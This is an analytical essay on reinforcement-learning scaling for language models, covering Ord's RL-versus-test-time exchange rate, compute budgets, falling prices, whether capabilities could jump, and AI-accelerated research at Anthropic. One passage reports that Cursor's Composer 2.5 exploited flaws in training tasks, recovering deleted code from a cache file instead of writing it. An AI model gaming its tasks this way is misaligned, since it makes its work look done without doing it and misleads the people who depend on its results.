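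Whether a tenfold step is worth paying for also depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose a developer has spent R on RL and expects to spend S on answering questions over the model's lifetime. Increasing RL compute tenfold costs another 9R. Achieving the same gain through longer reasoning multiplies S by about 3.2 at Ord's exchange rate, which costs another 2.2S. RL is therefore cheaper if R is less than about a quarter of S (own calculation, assuming that every question needs the better answer and that RL doesn't lengthen the answers).

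So a company with many customers can still have good reason to scale RL at a poor exchange rate. Ord says the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, and he calls the step from o1 to o3 a very good deal for OpenAI. By the calculation above, a tenfold step becomes a bad deal once RL spending passes about a quarter of what the company spends on generating answers.

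### RL's share of training compute

Public figures for RL compute range from less than 0.01% of pretraining compute to more than 100%. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of its pretraining compute, and cost around $1 million. The estimate assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL.

The estimate now looks too high. Given the number of attempts and the length limits that Guo and colleagues report, R1-Zero generated at most about 0.2 trillion tokens (own calculation). R1's training differed somewhat from R1-Zero's, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold gap. Khatri and colleagues' figure of 3.75% for R1-Zero is more credible.

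Epoch AI found even lower shares for two other models. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 GPU-hours for RL, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of its original base model, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both were first trained to imitate chains of thought, many of them written by other companies' reasoning models, so they benefited from those companies' RL. Their low shares are good evidence that a follower can catch up with little RL compute of its own, but little evidence of how much the first developer needs.

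Grok 4's RL compute had roughly caught up with its pretraining compute, according to xAI's launch chart. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't reached that point but were probably close. Epoch AI had expected that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest training runs within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as overall training compute.

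The clearest disclosure from 2026 concerns Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. According to Digital Applied, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, and post-training took more compute than pretraining had. If post-training was all RL and used only as much compute as pretraining, the twentyfold increase multiplied total compute by 1.9, and a second twentyfold increase would multiply it by 10.5 (own calculation).

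Cursor's later models start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer that gets its base model for free never has the cheap phase Ord describes, because RL is a large part of its spending from the start. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Ord's argument would explain this move if Cursor's RL had outgrown its base model, though Cursor doesn't give that as its reason.

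Cursor is a poor guide to the share at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose base models probably cost far more to pretrain.

### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

Ord's budget argument would matter less if RL mostly made models better at the same reasoning length, since a developer pays for that improvement once. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the gain is of this kind by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model he assumes it was trained from, an October 2024 release that users call Sonnet 3.6.

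He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and used it to estimate what the model would score with as few tokens as Sonnet 3.6. The gap between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain at equal token count, and the rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
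|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each answer cost about 30 times as much.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half the gain to training. They compared Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 with thinking mode off. Even then, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, so Ho and Berg's figure for training included some of the benefit of length. Ord's method corrects for this. His figures for the mock AIME are the least reliable because Sonnet 3.6 scored close to zero, where a linear trend can't hold. But when he used an S-curve, he still attributed more of the gain to longer reasoning than to training.

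If Anthropic improved the model in other ways before the RL stage, RL's contribution at equal length was even smaller than the table indicates. A more serious problem is that the two contributions aren't separate. Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of 30 times as many tokens because RL had taught it to, and nothing in the data suggests that Sonnet 3.6 would have gained 28 points by writing more. Ord agrees that RL made the longer reasoning useful. His percentages are therefore a poor guide to what caused the gain, though they describe well when developers pay for it.

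They also cover only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, and later steps may differ. Ord found that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which means it performs better at equal length and lowers the cost of each answer.

### Information per operation

Ord has also proposed a reason why RL should be expensive, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pretraining, the model learns something from every token, about 3 bits by Ord's estimate once training is well under way. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it learns only whether a whole attempt succeeded. If the chance of success is p, the result carries

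H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 1%. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, RL therefore provides at most a 30,000th as much information per token as pretraining, and with attempts of a million tokens at most a 3-millionth (own calculation). Ord's range for the loss of information per hour of training is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

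Not all information is equally useful, though. Learning whether a proof worked may help a model more than learning the exact wording of a web page. The argument also can't explain a shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, its line would shift four tenfold steps to the right but be just as steep. Ord accepted this objection when a reader raised it.

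For the slope to fall, RL has to become less informative as training goes on, and lengthening attempts have that effect. Ord pointed out that R1-Zero's attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length is proportional to the number of steps S, total compute C grows as S², and a score that rises by b points per tenfold increase in steps follows

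R = a + b log10(S) = a′ + (b/2) log10(C)

The slope is half as large when measured against compute instead of training steps. This could explain the whole difference between o1's two lines if its score rose as steeply with training steps as with test-time compute, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

If response length grows as S^k, where S is the number of training steps, the slope against compute is b/(k + 1), where b is the slope against steps. In one run by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the slope was 31 points per tenfold increase in steps and 22 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. For that run, k is therefore about 0.4, and the slope against compute is about 30% lower than the slope against steps, rather than the 50% lower it would be if length grew in proportion to steps (own calculation).

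Long attempts would then account for part of the large amount of compute RL needs. A developer could limit their length, but would risk losing the gains from longer reasoning. It could also extract more information from each attempt. Cursor writes that its attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single bad decision hardly affects the final reward. When Composer 2.5 called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the reminder changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the reminder. This provides a signal for particular tokens, as pretraining does.

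Each further step takes harder training problems as well as more compute, because a model learns little from problems it mostly gets right. Cursor created harder problems while training Composer 2.5, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. The model exploited flaws in some of these tasks. In one case, it recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of writing it again.

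### A million times or a few hundred

The slope ratio behind Ord's exchange rate comes from one benchmark, the AIME. On other benchmarks, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured test-time gains of 0.1 to 11.7 points per tenfold step, but nobody has published RL slopes for the same models on the same tests. Even on the AIME, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found RL slopes of 13 and 22 points in two runs that differed mainly in their training problems.

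Ord's checks against later models depend on assumed RL budgets, including the one for GPT-5. His figures for the o1-to-o3 step, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, are only illustrative. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o. If so, differences between base models can't explain the gains, which makes the comparisons somewhat better evidence about post-training. But they still don't separate the effect of more RL compute from the effects of better training problems and methods.

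Ord's millionfold figure also conflicts with Jones's experiments, in which ten times the training compute was worth about 15 times the test-time compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute was worth 15 × 15, or 225, times the test-time compute, rather than the 1,000 times behind Ord's figure. Squaring 225 gives about 51,000, a twentieth of Ord's figure.

The next table shows how the result changes with the two assumptions (own calculation). The ratio in the first column is the number of tenfold steps in RL compute that match one tenfold step in test-time compute.

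| Ratio of RL steps to test-time steps | 100 times the training equals 1,000 times the test-time compute | 100 times the training equals 225 times the test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Ord's rounded figure) | 1,000,000 times | 51,000 times |
| 1.8 (slopes of 30 and 16.5) | 285,000 times | 19,000 times |
| 1 (equal slopes) | 1,000 times | 225 times |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 4,000, from a 225-fold increase in RL compute to a millionfold increase. Even for the lowest estimate, a laboratory whose RL and pretraining compute were already equal would need 113 times its current total training compute (own calculation). A very rich company might manage that over several years, but nobody could manage a millionfold increase.

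Jones's result is also an odd measure of pretraining, because the Hex networks learned entirely through RL. In Hex, a 10-fold increase in RL compute did as much as a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, whereas in Ord's reading of the o1 charts it did only as much as about a 3-fold increase. Ord's use of the result is defensible, since the Hex networks started from nothing and their training did the job that pretraining does for a language model. But the result shows that RL doesn't always give poor returns relative to test-time compute.

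Ord's figure of "something like" a million extrapolates well beyond the data. At 15 points per step, six tenfold steps would add 90 points, nearly the full range of the AIME, so no single curve on that benchmark could confirm the figure. It is best read as an argument that the number is large.

### Better recipes

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that more test-time compute is often more cost-effective than more RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, and that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers.

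It also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of training costs, and that OpenAI has probably improved its methods since. As an example, it cites a comparison where one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used.

If the slope doubles, the multiple of compute needed for a given gain falls to its square root. The 10,000-fold increase becomes a hundredfold one, which makes RL and test-time compute about equally effective. Improvements in the recipe could therefore mean that Ord's exchange rate no longer holds. However, Epoch AI notes that the comparison used much less compute than o1 and o3. A steep slope in a small run may also just mean that the model reaches its ceiling sooner, as the ScaleRL runs did. The example is good evidence that the slope isn't fixed, but weak evidence that a leading laboratory has doubled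 it at full scale.

### Falling prices and distillation

Epoch AI also replies that longer reasoning gets cheaper over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year (own calculation). Epoch AI roughly estimated the general trend at five- to tenfold a year.

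Roodman and Bye (2026) later found a faster decline. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they calculated the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold per year overall, with declines of 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the average decline as 47% per quarter since 2023.

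With prices falling 13-fold per year, an answer that needs ten times as much computation returns to its original price in about 11 months (own calculation). But Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows, from an annual rate of 75-fold just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

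Other measures give much smaller declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving annually. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

These results are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach an old score, while buyers often move on to models that produce longer reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of decline moved by 0.49 log points a year. The rates also depend on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year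 on MATH500 but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME. A company can also lower its price by selling below cost, without becoming more efficient.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one, is one cause of the decline. A laboratory can pay for a large RL run once and transfer some of the gains to models that are much cheaper to operate. Muennighoff and colleagues showed with a small training run how cheap distillation can be. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so prices based on benchmark scores may exaggerate the savings. Models below a certain size probably can't become capable agents through any amount of distillation.

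The falling price of reaching a given benchmark score is a strong reply to the claim that longer reasoning creates a lasting burden, but it doesn't make the next RL run much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold per year, which is much slower than the decline in the price of a benchmark score. Forecasters also can't simply add that decline to the gains from RL, because part of the decline comes from RL that taught models to reach the same answer in fewer tokens.

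### Ord's forecast and the progress of 2026

In October 2025, Ord expected another tenfold increase in RL to bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version, he wrote that a 10- or 100-fold increase could bring "another jump or two". He added that the field might be losing its ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

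A year later, progress has not visibly slowed. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI still described the rise as linear in November 2026. Not all of the gains have come from longer reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps than its predecessor.

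This counts against the broader worry that more compute would stop improving ability. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that cheap RL was ending, because laboratories may have paid the higher price. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold per year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. At Anthropic's rate, a budget grows 5.5-fold in about 15 months (own calculation), so even the first expensive tenfold step was affordable. Most of that money may have gone to other uses, such as serving customers.

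The progress of 2026 also didn't come from RL compute alone. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI relied on post-training for 18 months and then fixed its pretraining problems, which gave it a second source of improvement. Pretraining also affects the results of RL. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor continued pretraining its base model on code before RL, and that a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues found in chess. Someone who compared only the RL budgets of two models would credit RL with gains that came from a better base model.

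A fair test of Ord's slope would be to train the same base model twice with the same recipe, using ten times as much RL compute the second time, and compare scores at equal reasoning length. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 come closer to this than most pairs of models because they share a base model, but Cursor also changed the training tasks and the learning method between them. The leading laboratories could run this comparison, but as of late 2025 they were treating curves of score against RL compute as confidential.

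## Does the regularity rule out a capability jump?

If each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last, it is tempting to conclude that AI ability cannot jump. That conclusion combines four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- With a fixed recipe, a model's score will not rise suddenly as RL compute grows.
- The best models will not improve suddenly over calendar time.
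- No new recipe or learning method will bring a sudden gain.
- The practical effects of AI will not arrive suddenly.

The published curves bear directly only on the claim about a fixed recipe, and only within the range of compute that somebody has measured.

### More compute with a fixed recipe

Within that range, the claim holds up well for broad sets of problems. Khatri and colleagues forecast the second half of a long run from its first half, and Zheng and colleagues forecast the ratings of game-playing agents at a hundred times the compute they had fitted, with moderate errors. The exceptions come from narrower sets, such as a family of puzzles on which Sun and colleagues' model went from below 1% to nearly 100% without any change in settings, because all the puzzles required the same missing skill. So even a fixed recipe can produce a jump as compute increases, although the published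 curves on broad benchmarks show none.

A smooth chart is weaker evidence about what happens beyond the range of compute it covers. Suppose broad jumps occur at random, on average once every two tenfold increases in compute. A chart that covers four tenfold increases, like OpenAI's second one, would then contain no jump about 14% of the time. If jumps came on average once every four tenfold increases, it would contain none 37% of the time (own calculations). The absence of a jump over that range therefore makes frequent jumps unlikely but is quite compatible with rare ones. Curves from several laboratories add less evidence than their number suggests, because a jump that takes more compute than anyone has used would be missing from all of them.

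### From compute to the calendar

How fast scores rise over time depends on the slope and on how quickly laboratories increase compute. If RL compute grows by a factor of G each year and the slope is b, then

points per year = b × log10(G)

The table (own calculation) uses Ord's slope for o1 on the AIME, 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. It assumes that the slope stays constant and that only RL compute changes.

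| Growth in RL compute | Tenfold steps per year | Points per year | Time to gain 33 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months | 3 | 49.5 | 8 months |
| Tenfold every year | 1 | 16.5 | 2 years |
| Fourfold every year | 0.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 years |

The same curve gives about 50 points a year in the top row and 10 in the bottom one. Both growth rates come from Epoch AI, which explained in 2025 why the faster one could not last. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with about ten times the RL compute. It could increase RL compute that quickly because RL still used much less than the largest training runs. Once RL reaches the size of those runs, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected the slowdown within a year or so if RL compute was already within a factor of 1,000 of the largest runs.

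Suppose RL compute starts at a hundredth of the largest training budget and grows tenfold every four months, while that budget grows fourfold a year. RL compute catches up after ten months, during which the score rises by about 41 points. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget, and the score rises by 8 points over the next ten months (own calculation). Someone who looked only at release dates would see a jump and then a near standstill, even though the relationship between score and compute had not changed.

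Epoch AI thought its forecast could be wrong in either direction. Laboratories might run short of suitable training problems before they ran short of chips. They might also need many experiments to find out which problems and reward methods work, and the final run's compute doesn't include the compute used for those experiments. On the other hand, better data and algorithms might have caused most of the early progress, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

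Reasoning models did bring a jump in calendar time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It applies them to four measures: Epoch's own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fits each trend to the models released up to a certain date, checks the forecast for the next six months, and repeats this with later dates.

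On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line did best. That benchmark gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL has not trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

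This is strong evidence of an acceleration in mathematics and programming, but it doesn't show that RL compute caused it. More test-time compute, heavier use of RL and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects. Several steadily accelerating curves also forecast almost as well as the two lines, so the exact pace is uncertain.

Nobody could have predicted reasoning models from the regular scaling laws that pretraining already followed. A smooth curve for one method gives little basis for predicting what the next method will do.

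### The case for gradual progress

The best argument for gradual progress is that results still look smooth even though laboratories have constantly changed their methods. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek used different models and training data. Microsoft AI's curve continues through several base models, repeated restarts and a sixteenfold increase in the length limit. If changes of that size mostly keep a trend going, the changes of the next few years may well do the same, and a new training method would not by itself be a reason to expect a jump.

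Forecasts from early data have also worked. Cost is another reason to expect slow progress. Ord argued that RL could not deliver even one more gain the size of a GPT generation at any affordable price. Epoch AI made a milder claim in 2025, that developers could still scale reasoning training further, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. High cost also makes surprises less likely, because a company has to arrange the chips and power for a much larger run well in advance, and it normally tries smaller runs first, which would show a steepening curve.

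Growth in other inputs may slow as well, and even some forecasters who expect very fast progress think so. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared real progress with their own scenario, in which AI automates AI research during 2027. They found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the following years, which would delay the scenario further unless AI sped up the research.

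The case against a jump is strongest for the next tenfold increase in compute with methods close to today's, and it weakens for larger increases. Successful forecasts for language models extrapolated to less than three times the compute used in the fit. The smoothness across many recipe changes also partly reflects which changes the laboratories kept and which curves they published. Ord's cost argument assumes that the present slope will hold.

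### A more efficient way to learn

The case for a possible jump is that the log-linear curve was measured with today's RL methods, and a method that learns more from each attempt would follow a different curve. Ord is pessimistic about how RL scales in language models, but he notes that RL, unlike imitation, has a record of taking systems past human ability through new ways of solving problems.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, made the positive case in 2025, arguing that AI was entering an "era of experience". As Shen and colleagues describe this view, systems would learn from the outcomes of their actions in an environment and so develop abilities beyond what they could imitate from people. The famous example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo, an earlier program that began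 by imitating human games.

Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models so far, because a model that starts from random parameters almost never earns a reward. In chess, a player that picks at random from 35 legal moves finds the best one about 3% of the time, and even random games sometimes end in checkmate, so a program has something to learn from. A language model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens would write a particular three-token answer once in 10^15 attempts (own calculation). Every current recipe therefore starts from a pretrained model. The lack of early rewards is a serious obstacle to dropping human data altogether, but a much weaker objection to a method that starts from a pretrained model and then learns from experience far more efficiently than current methods.

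There seems to be a lot of room for such a method. Ord estimates that today's RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does, and a better method might close part of that gap. If a new method needed a hundredth of the compute to reach every score, the line would shift left by two factors of ten. At o1's slope, this would raise scores by 33 points at the same compute (own calculation), so a laboratory that switched methods would see a jump in scores relative to compute.

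The change could happen faster in calendar time because the old method needed so much compute. Suppose a new method is first shown to work in a run of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs in 2025 used more than 10^26, so a laboratory would already own enough chips for three more tenfold increases. At o1's slope, those increases would add about 50 points almost as soon as engineers could make the method work at that scale (own calculation). The o1 and o3 releases were similar, in that RL expanded into computing capacity that companies had built for pretraining.

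Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, makes one of the most far-reaching versions of the argument in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects a future method closer to human learning to replace language models, and thinks it could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research and relatively little compute. The human brain is the main evidence that such efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how close anyone is to building such a method. If engineers had to develop it through many partial successes, it would produce several modest gains instead of one large jump.

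The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds a middle position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. On this view, AI may help to supply the missing abilities.

A new method might also improve smoothly with compute. When Jones trained networks to play Hex with AlphaZero's algorithm, their ratings rose steadily with compute. For a jump to occur, the new method would only need to reach the same performance with far less compute than the old one, or improve much faster as compute increases. The current curves are not evidence against either possibility, but they don't make either likely.

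### Practical thresholds

Gradual progress in ability can have sudden effects on what people do with it. Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes, checking an AI agent's attempt takes 15, and a failed attempt means doing the task by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating saves an average of

60p − 15 minutes

Delegating the task makes sense only when the agent's success rate is above 25%. Use of the agent can jump from never to always at that threshold, but the benefit grows gradually. At 30%, the worker still saves only 3 minutes (own calculation). For the benefit to jump too, many tasks would have to depend on the same missing skill, or the effects would have to reinforce themselves.

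Coding agents may have crossed a threshold of the simpler kind in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) found in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon that began in 2024. They thought the shift might have been even bigger outside the benchmarks, because coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

Revenue growth gives this some support. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from adding the companies together. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total increases,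 even if neither company's growth does.

That effect probably doesn't explain all of it. For combined revenue to grow 8-fold at those rates, Anthropic would have needed at least two thirds of it at the start of the year (own calculation), but Todd wrote of Anthropic's majority as still to come. Still, a few months of revenue is a noisy measure, and revenue reflects prices and marketing as well as ability.

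Forecasts of practical effects also depend on how capable a model must be to have those effects, which benchmark curves don't measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues track a milestone at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo had thought this would take models that could complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. After using Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the requirement to one-year tasks. He estimated at the time that the time horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months (own calculation) without any change in the trend.

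### When AI improves the recipe

Of AI's practical uses, AI research has the most obvious potential to reinforce itself. In an "intelligence explosion", better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, and cites Ramez Naam as a critic who argued in September 2026 that no such explosion was imminent. Experts were also divided before the latest evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a July 2025 workshop. Some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

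A small change to the log-linear equation shows how this feedback could work:

R = a + b log10(mC)

Effective compute is the compute C times m, the efficiency of the recipe relative to the original. With m = 10, a run achieves what the original recipe would have achieved with ten times the compute. If compute and efficiency both grow fourfold a year, the score rises by about 20 points a year at o1's slope. If AI research assistants make efficiency grow 64-fold a year instead, the score rises by about 40 points a year (own calculation). Each training run would still follow a curve with the same slope, even though scores would be rising twice as fast from year to year.

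In this example, compute still grows at its old rate, so efficiency has to improve three times as fast, measured in tenfold steps, to make overall progress twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic assessment, uses the same reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra estimates that efficiency gains must come 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

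The next step concerns the researchers. They need compute for experiments as well as working time. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster than before, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times but calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's estimate but doesn't strongly confirm it, since the calculation allows a wide range and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

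Whether the feedback leads to a jump in calendar time depends on whether AI improves at finding ideas faster than ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes a year. If each later gain takes 70% as long as the one before, ten of them take a little over three years. If each takes 120% as long, ten take 26 years (own calculation). The difference between these cases wouldn't show up in a curve of score against RL compute, because the curve holds the recipe fixed.

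### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late 2026

The best evidence of such feedback comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

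The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its direction. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out.

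Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement that readers have to take largely on trust, though a report by independent evaluators with this much access still deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself.

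In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has roughly doubled progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

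In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, based mainly on RL. The best models' pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but nostalgebraist points out that this was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, at different times, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale RL for reasoning arriving there a year later.

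METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because RL compute can grow quickly even when total training compute grows at its usual pace. If the total increases fourfold in a year and RL's share rises from 5% to 50%, RL compute grows 40-fold. At o1's slope, that would add 26 points, compared with 10 if the share had stayed the same (own calculation). METR may have considered this possibility, since Mowshowitz quotes its statement that Anthropic provided metrics on RL and on training compute in each domain. But the public version does not isolate how much RL compute contributed.

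If a one-time expansion of RL caused the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should slow once RL can grow only as fast as total compute, but if AI assistance is now the main cause, the pace should hold or increase. A quick answer is unlikely, however. After OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, nostalgebraist sees a roughly constant pace instead of the slowdown that Epoch AI's account of RL compute would suggest. Other improvements may have kept up the pace as RL growth slowed, and the same could happen at Anthropic.

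In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, Google DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment. The additional compute could have been used for pretraining, RL or both.

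Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The laboratory had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI systems help the company's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

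These statements are compatible if AI helps with much of the work but doesn't yet make capabilities rise faster. Four releases in quick succession show that a company can finish and ship models quickly, but all four may rest on the same advance. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it describes a measured trend, while "a major factor" is not quantified. The report does not refute METR's findings, since the two companies may differ in how well their models do research and in how they use them.

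### Forecasts from November 2026

METR's assessment dramatically changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded in February. The group now tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

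They interpret METR's results as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They used several methods to update the forecast:

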